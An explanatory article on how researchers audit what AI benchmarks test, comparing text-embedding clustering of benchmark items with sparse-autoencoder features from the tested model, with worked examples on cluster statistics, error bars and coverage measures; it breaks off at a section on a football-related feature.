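# Using Model Features and Text Embeddings to Find Out What AI Benchmarks Test

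## What it means for a test set to exercise an ability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers give to AI models to measure some ability. It is usually named after that ability, such as mathematical reasoning or coding, and its result is usually a single number. Readers can't tell from the name or the number whether the questions concentrate on a few topics, repeat one another, or share some accidental pattern such as length. To find out, researchers have begun to examine the questions, either by comparing their wording or by recording what happens inside a language model as it processes them.

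Two word problems show why the results are hard to interpret. In one, Candy owns 15 light blue, 45 dark blue, 40 light green and 50 dark green spools of thread, and the task is to find what percentage is blue. In the other, Gina owns five pairs of white socks, three of black and two of red, and the task is to find what percentage is red. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) pairs them as an example of repetition, attributing the thread problem to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and the socks problem to MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. It describes their mathematical structure as identical because both involve computing a ratio and expressing it as a percentage. They are almost identical, but the thread problem has one more step. The solver must add the two blues before dividing (60 out of 150, or 40%), while the number of red pairs is given (2 out of 10, or 20%).

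Whether the two problems test one ability or two depends on what it means for a question to "exercise" an ability. People who study benchmarks use the idea in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "exercise"

The loosest sense is mention, in which a question exercises a topic if its text is about that topic. The thread problem mentions sewing supplies and the socks problem mentions clothing. Both contain the word "percent". Neither contains "ratio" or "divide", though solving them requires working with a ratio and dividing. Anyone can check for mention by reading the question, without running a model.

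A model represents a topic or skill when its internal state, as it processes the question, carries information about that topic or skill. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields talk about representation, separates carrying information from three further properties: whether the information is useful for the task, whether it is in a format that later stages could easily read, and whether the system actually uses it. In the review's example, the brain of a rat in a maze may register the texture of the walls, although texture doesn't help the rat find the food. Similarly, the internal state of a language model working on the socks problem very probably distinguishes socks from spoons, although the answer would be 20% for either.

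A model needs a piece of information if it would get the question wrong without it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes two criteria, Information and Use, and tests for Use by erasing what the model's internal state carries about a property and checking whether performance suffers. Reading the information out is a weaker test. According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a model can use a property only if it is extractable, but it may not use every extractable property. If accuracy holds up after erasure, the model did not need the property. But *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns that a drop in accuracy does not by itself establish that the property mattered. The erasure may have damaged something else. What a model needs also depends on both the model and the question. A model that met the thread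 problem in training and memorised "40" does not need a ratio to answer it.

The last sense concerns whether scores vary with the ability. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If every model under comparison can compute percentages, the scores will not vary with that skill, even though each model may need it for the socks problem. Scores can also vary with a skill that nobody meant to test, such as putting the answer in the exact format that the scoring program accepts.

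What the thread and socks problems test therefore depends on which of the four senses is used. By mention, they test two different things, though both involve percentages. By representation, they probably test a mixture, since the model's state will carry the story as well as the arithmetic. By need, they test one skill plus an extra addition, for a model that works the answers out. By score, the answer depends on which models are tested, and if they all get both problems right, the pair measures no difference between them.

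### Items, constructs, coverage and redundancy

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its scoring rule. A construct is the ability or tendency that the benchmark's makers want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates GSM8K into construct, task and scoring rule. The construct, which the paper calls the "phenomenon", is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer.

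Nobody can directly observe the construct, the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the ability, when users care whether a system can do mathematics and care little how it does on one set of problems. Construct validity is how well the score supports claims about the construct.

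A benchmark's items are a sample from the much larger set its makers could have written, and that sample can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would be a poor guide to how well the model handles larger numbers. Even if every item in such a benchmark were a fair test of mathematics, the set as a whole would still leave out part of the construct.

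Coverage measures how much of a stated set of topics, abilities or internal features a benchmark's items exercise. It depends on the set as much as on the items. For example, a benchmark of percentage problems has full coverage of percentages but almost none of mathematics. A benchmark has a gap when its items barely exercise something in the set that they should.

Redundancy is the degree to which someone can remove items, or whole benchmarks, without changing what the results show about models. It also depends on the purpose. The socks problem may make the thread problem unnecessary for ranking ten models, but a hundred near-copies would be more useful than one problem for estimating how often a model slips on easy percentages, because they average out luck. *Qwen-Scope*, which measures redundancy using rankings and internal features, says that high redundancy does not make a benchmark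 poor.

### Comparing texts with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text. A neural network trained for the purpose produces it, and the training arranges the lists so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists *u* and *v* and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

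Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Real embeddings contain many numbers, but two per text are enough to show the arithmetic. If the thread problem's embedding is (3, 4) and the socks problem's is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A history question at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 with the thread problem and 0.28 with the socks problem. A clustering algorithm would group the thread and socks problems and leave out the history question. An auditor would then read a few items from each group and name the group.

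The similarity score of 0.96 doesn't show which shared property produced it. It may reflect the percentages, the counting of somebody's possessions by colour, or the wording of the final question. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls ordinary embeddings "dense" and explains that they make similarity searches fast but offer little control over which property counts as similar.

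### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, has 36 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for not interpreting activations one by one, which is that a single unit tends to respond in largely unrelated contexts.

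A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that re-describes the activations in a longer but mostly empty list. Write *x* for the activations on one token. The encoder computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from the result:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training sets the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. Each entry of *a* is a feature, and together the features form the SAE's dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, the dictionary has sixteen features for every number in *x*, about 65,000 in all. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, given by one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results.

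The function σ helps to keep most entries in the list at zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of doing this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The older one sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty, λ‖a‖₁, to the training error. The penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them, but it also shrinks the values of those it does use. The Top-k rule keeps the *k* largest entries and sets all the others to zero. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries use a *k* of 50 or 100, so at most that many features describe any one token.

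This training rewards rebuilding *x* from few entries, and nothing in it refers to topics, abilities or right answers. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could rebuild everything perfectly and have no interesting structure. In practice many features seem to respond to something recognisable, though this does not show that they would also appear in a different dictionary.

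The features come without labels, so a language model writes them. Paulo and colleagues run a large body of text through the model being studied and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they show a second language model forty excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern. To test the description, they give it to a scoring model, which has to identify which other excerpts activate the feature. Showing the second model only the strongest activations tends to produce a specific label that misses weaker cases, while drawing evenly from strong and weak ones can produce a label too broad to mean much. Jiang and colleagues show their labelling model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't.

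Such a label describes what activates a feature, which can differ from how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition but makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An auditor who knew only what activates the feature would classify it under commerce.

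Papers disagree about how much an active feature shows about a model's ability. *Qwen-Scope* calls each one a "micro-capability". *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses features for a similar audit but does not treat activation as competence, and measures ability only through the benchmark's own scoring. The second approach is safer, because a feature for percentages can be active on a question that the model still gets wrong.

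### From tokens to items

An SAE gives values for each token, but an audit needs one value for each item. Pooling is the rule that turns the token values into an item value. For example, a feature might have the values 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 on an item of five tokens.

Last-token pooling keeps the value at the final token, which is 0. *Qwen-Scope* uses it to analyse benchmarks, which makes some sense because the model has processed the whole question by that token and is about to answer. Average pooling divides the sum of the values by the number of tokens, giving 1.2. Bohacek and colleagues choose it so that long items do not dominate. Maximum pooling, which Jiang and colleagues choose, takes the largest value, 6.

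If "active" means "above zero", the average and the maximum always give the same set of active features for an item, because feature values here are never negative. The values themselves can differ widely. If a feature is 6 on one token and zero on the rest, lengthening the item to fifty tokens lowers the average to 0.12 but leaves the maximum at 6. A feature that is active earlier in the item can also be zero at the last token, so using only the last token can miss it. With a *k* of 50, an item can activate at most 50 features at its last token, but up to 3,000 across sixty tokens. Feature counts from audits with different pooling rules are therefore not comparable.

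### Two toy benchmarks

A benchmark's feature footprint is the set of features that at least one of its items activates. Here are two invented benchmarks of four items each, with the features each item activates.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 2} | 3 features |
| Benchmark B | {1, 2} | {3, 4} | {5, 6} | {7, 8} | 8 features |

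The footprints show that A's items activate similar features in this model, as measured with this dictionary, and B's items do not. Deleting items 2 and 4 from A leaves its footprint unchanged, while deleting any one item from B removes two features from its footprint. A footprint does not record how often a feature is active, so feature 3, which is active on one item in A, counts as much as feature 1, which is active on all of them.

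A larger footprint also does not necessarily mean better coverage. Suppose the features that matter for the construct are 1, 2 and 9. Both benchmarks reach 1 and 2 but miss 9, and B's six other features are irrelevant. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage in a similar way, over a stated set of task-relevant features, and proves that clusters of dense embeddings can only approximate it. The proof depends on this definition. If the set were instead a list of school topics, features would be the approximation.

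The features could be labelled thread, blue, socks, red, apples, baskets, buses and seats. B could consist of four percentage problems with different stories, which together have all eight features but need only one skill. A could consist of three questions about blue thread and one about thread and socks. Its footprint would be three features, but the four questions could each need a different skill, such as calculating a percentage, finding a probability, converting units and writing a short proof. If three models scored 4, 2 and 0 on A and all scored 4 on B, the models' scores would differ only on A, the benchmark with the smaller footprint. All of this is consistent with the footprints, because they record only which features are represented, while skills and scores belong to other senses of "exercise".

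Researchers disagree about which evidence should settle what a benchmark exercises. Some think auditors should compare the wording of the items, because anyone can inspect it and it stays the same whichever model is tested. Others think auditors should look at which internal features the items activate, because a benchmark tests a model, which may group items differently from a human reader or an outside embedding. A third group thinks only differences in scores, or changes in answers after someone alters the items or the model, can show what a benchmark measures.

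## The case for comparing the text of test items

The items in a benchmark can be studied as text before any model answers them. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) hold that an auditor can learn from the dataset alone how well its items represent the intended domain and how closely they resemble real use, while other properties emerge only once models or users interact with it. If they are right, an auditor who wants to know what a benchmark covers should read its items, and embeddings make it possible to compare thousands of them.

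Embedding the items also needs no access to the tested model, because the embedding model is a separate program that anyone can run. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't release the models' activations, so outsiders can't record which features an item activates.

Comparing the text of test items also costs little. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five safety benchmarks, and its chosen set-up took about 70 seconds on one modest data-centre chip. Using a language model for such work costs far more. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which compares embedding models with language models on tasks such as clustering and retrieval, used cut-down versions of the tasks because one pass over the full suite would have cost hundreds of dollars per language model.

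The best argument for embeddings may be that they put every benchmark in one space. Safety benchmarks sort harms differently. BeaverTails has 14 categories and AILuminate has 12, while AEGIS 2.0 has 12 core categories and lets annotators describe other risks in their own words. Nobody can compare their coverage by matching category names. An embedding model gives each prompt a position from its text alone, so an auditor can see which regions of the space each benchmark fills and can add user requests to the same space.

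### From prompts to labelled clusters

Bennion and colleagues' study shows each step of the usual pipeline. They used the three benchmarks just named, plus WildGuardMix and a set from the company GretelAI. The items in all five are prompts meant to draw a harmful answer from a chatbot. The team calculated that it needed 1,635 prompts from each benchmark, 8,175 in all, and dropped prompts of extreme length.

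They embedded each prompt with MiniLM, a small, fast model whose common version produces 384 numbers per text. They also tried MPNet, a model of similar size.

The team then reduced each embedding to two numbers with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which links each text to its nearest neighbours and looks for a two-dimensional layout that keeps linked texts together and pushes unlinked ones apart. The user sets the number of neighbours, and the team considered 15 and 30. They also tried t-SNE, an older method with a similar aim.

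K-means then splits the points into *k* clusters. It starts from *k* initial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns *k* clusters for any data, including points scattered at random.

The user also has to choose *k*. The elbow method plots the total squared distance between points and their centres against *k*, and looks for the value beyond which extra clusters help little. The silhouette score compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the next one. Let *a* be a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

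s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters barely separate. Suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and k-means pairs the first two and the last two. For the item at 0, *a* is 1 and *b* is 5.5, so its score is 0.82. If the second pair lay at 2 and 3 instead, *b* would fall to 2.5 and the score to 0.6.

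The elbow method suggested five clusters for the safety prompts, while the silhouette score suggested six. The team chose six, partly because they expected a higher number based on the AEGIS 2.0 categories. To name the clusters, they gave GPT-4 four prompts from near each centre and asked it to pick labels from the AEGIS 2.0 list. The labels included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

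The resulting map showed that GretelAI's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer who tested a chatbot only on GretelAI's set would learn a good deal about whether the chatbot leaks personal data but much less about how it responds to suicidal users.

The benchmarks also differ in prompt length. The median prompt is 55 to 136 characters long in AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, and over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. These last two are also the benchmarks that Bennion and colleagues single out for their leanings. The team names length as a possible confound, and the map can't show how much of the grouping comes from it.

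AILuminate offers a rough check on the pipeline because its makers know what they put into it. MLCommons, the industry association behind it, ordered equal numbers of prompts for each of 12 hazard categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar analysis of those prompts, using MiniLM embeddings, 13 k-means clusters and labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 labeled two clusters "violent crimes" and another two "intellectual property", which left at most 11 different labels for the 12 categories. The clusters therefore matched MLCommons's categories only roughly.

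### Separation before and after projection

The best set-up in Bennion and colleagues' study had a silhouette score of 0.47, which they take as a sign of clear boundaries between kinds of harm. A prompt with that score is almost twice as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. But they measured those distances after UMAP rearranged the points. They also chose the embedding model, the projection and its settings to make the score high, so a fairly high score is unsurprising.

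Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, catalogued 129 collections of prompts and analysed seven of them in detail, including business prompts, medical questions and general chat. They ran k-means with seven clusters on the full 384-dimensional MiniLM embeddings, without projecting them first, and got a silhouette score of 0.03.

The gap between 0.47 and 0.03 doesn't measure the effect of UMAP, because the two figures come from different texts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left benchmark prompts out of their seven sets. Still, medical questions and business prompts should probably separate at least as well as different kinds of harmful request, so the projection may have created part of the 0.47.

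*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE can produce a perfectly clustered plot from data with almost no separation. This is possible because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. Suppose texts in the same cluster are always 1 apart and texts in different clusters are always 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44, and the score drops to 0.04, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plot.

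The theorem doesn't cover UMAP, but adding a constant to every distance leaves UMAP's links unchanged too, because UMAP subtracts each text's distance to its nearest neighbour from its distances to other texts before weighting them. In simulations, *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) found that UMAP usually shrank small gaps between groups and widened larger ones, sometimes dramatically. *DCSI* (2023), a paper on measuring separation, notes that UMAP tends to produce compact, round clusters that don't intertwine. Such clusters score well on the silhouette.

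A low silhouette score in the full embedding space doesn't mean there are no groups. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) warns that data can have a poor silhouette score and still yield a good layout. Part of the reason is that a large relative difference in cosine similarity can become a small relative difference in distance. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of *c* corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c). If texts on the same topic have a similarity of 0.2 and texts on different topics 0.05, a fourfold difference, the distances are 1.26 and 1.38 and the silhouette score is only 0.08. Zhang and colleagues' clusters carried information even though their silhouette score was 0.03. Their purity was 0.56, which means that 56% of the prompts came from the most common dataset in their cluster.

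Bergam and colleagues' construction also partly supports this reply. Adding a constant changes the distances between texts but not which texts are nearest neighbours. A projected map can therefore group prompts correctly while greatly overstating the gaps between groups. The finding that GretelAI emphasises privacy depends only on the grouping. The claim that safety prompts fall "naturally" into six distinct kinds of harm also depends on the gaps, and a score of 0.47 on a tuned projection is weak evidence for that claim.

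### Testing for clusters in the full space

The Hopkins statistic tests whether data bunch together without projecting them or choosing *k*. The auditor draws a small random sample of items and measures the distance *w* from each to its nearest neighbour. The auditor then scatters the same number of artificial points evenly over the space and measures the distance *u* from each of those to the nearest item. The statistic is

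H = Σuᵈ / (Σuᵈ + Σwᵈ)

where *d* is the number of dimensions. If the items lie at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and *H* is about 0.5. If the items bunch together, most artificial points land in empty space and *H* moves towards 1. Wright (2022), in *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?*, gives two examples from forestry. A plot of Japanese pine saplings averages 0.48, and a plot of redwood seedlings, which visibly grow in clumps, averages 0.79.

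In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used MiniLM embeddings to calculate the statistic for 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. The values ranged from 0.609 for the copyright prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.896 for the world history questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The value for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, was 0.707. Llewellyn and colleagues read these values as consistent evidence of clusters.

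This evidence of clustering is weaker than it looks. According to *Feature Space Topology Control via Hopkins Loss* (2025), values above 0.75 indicate clustering at 90% confidence. Only four of the fifteen sets exceed that value, and three of those four have 64 prompts or fewer, while Wright recommends more than 100 items. Wright also shows that the statistic depends on the shape of the region the data occupy. Points spread evenly inside a circle had a median of 0.75, only because the artificial points also fell in the corners of the surrounding square. Embeddings occupy a small and oddly shaped part of their space, so even items that formed a single loose cloud would probably score above 0.5.

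The exponent is also a problem. Llewellyn and colleagues leave it out, which amounts to setting *d* to 1, and Wright calls this incorrect for anything but one-dimensional data. But the correct exponent is hard to use on embeddings because it magnifies small differences. With 384 dimensions, *H* would be 0.98 if every *u* were just 1% longer than every *w*.

A more direct way to check for separate groups is to plot a histogram of the distances between all pairs of items. If the items form tight groups, many pairs are close and many are far apart, so the histogram has more than one peak, whereas a single cloud gives only one. Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016), in *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*, tried this on 17,000 simulated datasets. The better of their two tests for extra peaks, the Dip test, detected real clusters at least 97.9% of the time and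 never reported clusters in a single cloud. Their simulations had at most ten dimensions, so an auditor would need to check the test on embeddings, but it is a better starting point than a coloured map.

### What clusters do to error bars

Clusters of similar items affect how precisely a benchmark measures a model. The usual error bar on a score is calculated as if every item were an independent draw. But if a benchmark contains 25 rewordings of one request, a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the rest, so the other 24 add less information than 24 different requests would.

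Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits to Kish:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of items in a family, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same family. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. If they came in families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the 520 prompts would be as informative as about 153 independent ones. For a model that failed half of them, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 4.3 percentage points to 7.9.

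Kaur picked the 25 and the 0.1 for illustration. Real values of ρ can be much higher. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports ordinary and cluster-adjusted standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with known families. In DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, a family is a set of questions about one passage. In MGSM, it is one mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column gives the value of ρ calculated from these errors with the formula, assuming all families in a benchmark are equally large.

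| Benchmark | Items | Families | Average family size | Adjusted ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H also has several questions per passage, but it loses little information because these groups of questions are small and answers within them are only weakly related.

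The makers of these benchmarks built the families in, so nobody needed embeddings to find them. Most benchmarks don't record their families, but text clustering can identify them and so supply *m*. Clustering can't supply ρ, because items with similar wording need not get similar scores. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) therefore defines redundancy in text and redundancy in rankings separately.

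Llewellyn and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in one statistical model. They treat the number of clusters, *S*, as unknown and begin with a broad guess centred on about half the number of prompts. For each value of *S* that they draw, a clustering algorithm groups the prompts by cosine similarity. The method assumes that the tested model succeeds equally often on all prompts in a cluster, and it estimates that success rate from the model's answers. Values of *S* whose clusters explain the answers well get more weight. The final score is the average over clusters,

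p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_S) / S

so each cluster counts once, however many prompts it has.

They tested this on four small sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses, with 36 to 64 prompts per set. The targets were two old, small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, which answered every prompt 25 times. Their method predicted held-out results with 4% to 73% less error than methods that ignore clusters. It also implied that simply counting prompts overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

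The correction considerably changed one comparison, on prompts that try to make a model print raw terminal control codes. In the plain average, these attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. The corrected rates were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from attacks that resembled one another.

Clustering lowers the effective sample size, which should widen an error bar, but here the corrected intervals were narrower than the plain ones. For Mamba on the control-code prompts, the plain interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%. The corrected interval describes the average over the clusters in the benchmark, which 25 answers per prompt are enough to estimate precisely. It leaves out the uncertainty about which kinds of attack the benchmark's makers happened to include. Someone who wants to know how a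 model would fare against new kinds of attack needs the wider error bar that the design effect gives.

Counting each cluster once also changes what the score means. Suppose a model passes eight near-copies of one item and fails two unrelated items. Its plain score is 80%, but its average over the three clusters is 33%. The lower score is fairer if the eight copies are an accident of how the benchmark was written. If the makers included eight because users often make such requests, the higher score is closer to what users would experience.

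### Dependence on the embedding model

The obvious objection is that the clusters reflect the embedding model as much as the benchmark. A different embedding model, number of neighbours or value of *k* would produce a different map. The researchers who ran the embedding studies accept that this can happen, and some have measured how much it matters.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with real user queries twice, once with MiniLM and once with TF-IDF, an older method that represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. Both times the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. Llewellyn and colleagues also tried both methods in their model. The two did about equally well in most tests, and TF-IDF did better on the control-code prompts. MiniLM did much better only on a set of prompts that ask a model to repeat a word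 forever. With Mamba as the target, MiniLM reduced the error from 22.0 to 13.8, while TF-IDF reduced it only to 20.7. They also had people group the prompts by hand, and predictions based on the MiniLM clusters came close to those based on the human groups.

These checks suggest that a large difference between datasets can persist when the embedding method changes, while finer results may not. Bennion and colleagues compared their set-ups by silhouette score and speed, which doesn't show whether the leanings they found are stable. A more useful check would repeat the whole analysis with MPNet, with t-SNE and with five or eight clusters, and report only the leanings that appear every time. Each run takes about a minute, so anyone with the prompts could do this quickly.

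It would not catch a mistake that all embedding models share. For example, they could all put the thread problem next to a question about sewing. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which uses embeddings to choose small subsets of benchmark prompts, states that it assumes closeness in the embedding reflects similarity that matters for the tested ability. The paper adds that this assumption may fail for highly specialised benchmarks, where nearly every item uses the same vocabulary and the wording doesn't reflect the differences in skill.

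## The case for using the model's own features

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps*, Bohacek and colleagues describe benchmark items by the features of a sparse autoencoder, because these features come from a model's own activations and have labels. They give two reasons for not using an outside embedding model. First, its embedding space is separate from the tested model, so an empty region may reflect a distinction that the tested model doesn't make. Second, text embeddings are dense and entangled, with each number mixing many properties, so nobody can say what a given axis stands for.

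The point about entanglement is the weaker of the two, since an auditor can also make embeddings sparse. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) combines the embedding of a word in its context with the probabilities that language models give that word, then trains a sparse autoencoder on them to find coherent features that show where one model does better than another.

The point about the tested model has some experimental support. *Less is Enough* argues, similarly, that measuring the diversity of training data from its text ignores how the variation affects what a model learns. It found a correlation of 0.95 between the share of task-relevant features that a training set activated and performance after training. On a test of instruction following, adding 2,000 examples written to activate missing features worked about as well as adding 300,000 examples from an earlier method. But this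 evidence is about training sets, where a missing feature may be something the model never learns. A feature missing from a test matters only if including it would have changed what the test shows.

Bohacek and colleagues explain their method, Competency Gaps, by comparing benchmarks to school exams. A good overall mark can hide a kind of question that the student keeps getting wrong, which they call a model gap. The exam can also leave out topics it was supposed to cover, which they call a benchmark gap. They measure the two separately.

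### Measuring coverage

The method uses average pooling. Write a(c, i, j) for the value of feature *c* on token *j* of item *i*, which has nᵢ tokens. The feature's activation on the item is then

s(c, i) = (1 / nᵢ) Σⱼ a(c, i, j)

Adding this up over all items in a benchmark gives the feature's total, T(c). Coverage divides that total by the average total of all *K* features in the dictionary:

coverage(c) = T(c) / [(T(1) + T(2) + … + T(K)) / K]

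In a dictionary of three features with totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average total is 3, so the coverages are 2, 1 and 0. A coverage of 1 means the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature.

Dividing by the average puts large and small benchmarks on the same scale, but it also makes coverage relative. If the first total rose from 6 to 12, the average would rise to 5, and the second feature's coverage would fall from 1 to 0.6, although the items activate it as much as before. Copying every item ten times would leave every feature's coverage unchanged. Coverage in this sense is a feature's share of the total activation, so it doesn't show how many items involve the feature.

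Bohacek and colleagues average a feature's coverage over all the benchmarks in a suite, counting zero wherever the feature is never active. A feature with a coverage of 2 in one benchmark out of ten, and 0 in the rest, averages 0.2. They call a feature missing if its average is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A missing feature can still be weakly active somewhere, since a coverage of 0.05 in one benchmark out of ten averages only 0.005. They call the lowest tenth of the remaining features underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented, so every suite will have underrepresented features, however balanced it is.

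### Ten benchmarks seen through Llama

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All five are small and far less capable than the best models of 2026. The method requires access to a model's activations and a published dictionary with labels. Where a dictionary exists, the audit typically adds only a few percent to the compute needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model on the items.

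The main suite has ten benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics. Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, and Vectara tests whether a model summarizes articles faithfully. LogicBench, Social IQA, WinoGrande and AGI Eval (which uses questions from human exams) test various kinds of reasoning. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias.

The fullest results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), the dictionary takes the activations at layer 19 as input and has a sparsity count of 91, meaning that about 91 features are active on a typical token.

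Most features had low coverage, and a few had a great deal. Every benchmark except Vectara missed at least 30% of the dictionary, and 314 features, about 1%, were missing from the whole suite. Many of the missing and least-covered features concern the assistant itself, with labels that describe it explaining its limitations, asking for more information, or keeping professional boundaries during role-play. Features for regulatory compliance were missing too. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks put a lot of weight on authority and following instructions, and neglect polite refusal and discussion of the AI itself.

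Some of the unevenness follows from how sparse autoencoders work. If only 91 features out of tens of thousands are active on a token, any modest collection of text will activate some features often and many hardly at all. A random sample of web pages would very probably look uneven too, so the skew means little without that comparison.

The finding about the assistant also has a more mundane explanation. In the main analysis, Bohacek and colleagues recorded features only while the model read the items, and left out its replies. A feature for an assistant explaining why it needs more information would tend to be active in a reply, but not while the model reads a mathematics problem. The dictionary probably contains many such features because Goodfire trained it on chats. Still, when the team included replies in a separate analysis of chatbot-arena conversations, a feature for rejecting inappropriate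 requests was again among the least covered, so leaving out replies can't explain the whole finding.

The team also used a language model, Gemini, to sort through long lists of features. In their example prompt for missing features, they ask which ones are critical for evaluating language models and name metacognition, including the ability to reject requests, as one area to look for, so the resulting summary will tend to mention metacognition. The ranking by coverage is better evidence of what is missing, because it didn't depend on that prompt and several features about the assistant are at the bottom of it.

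This method can find a gap only if the model has a feature for the missing concept. If Llama had no feature for maritime law and a benchmark had no questions about it, the audit would show no gap. Bohacek and colleagues accept this limit, and say that their benchmark gaps are things the model represents but the benchmarks don't adequately test. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which of a model's existing abilities lack a test, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether a benchmark covers law.

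The published dictionary also doesn't cover everything the model represents. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary because they were harmful or never active. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. An auditor using this dictionary on a safety benchmark would have trouble seeing some of the content the benchmark is meant to test.

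### Why English football ranks so high

One of the ten best-covered features across the suite is labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams", though none of the ten benchmarks is designed to test knowledge of football.

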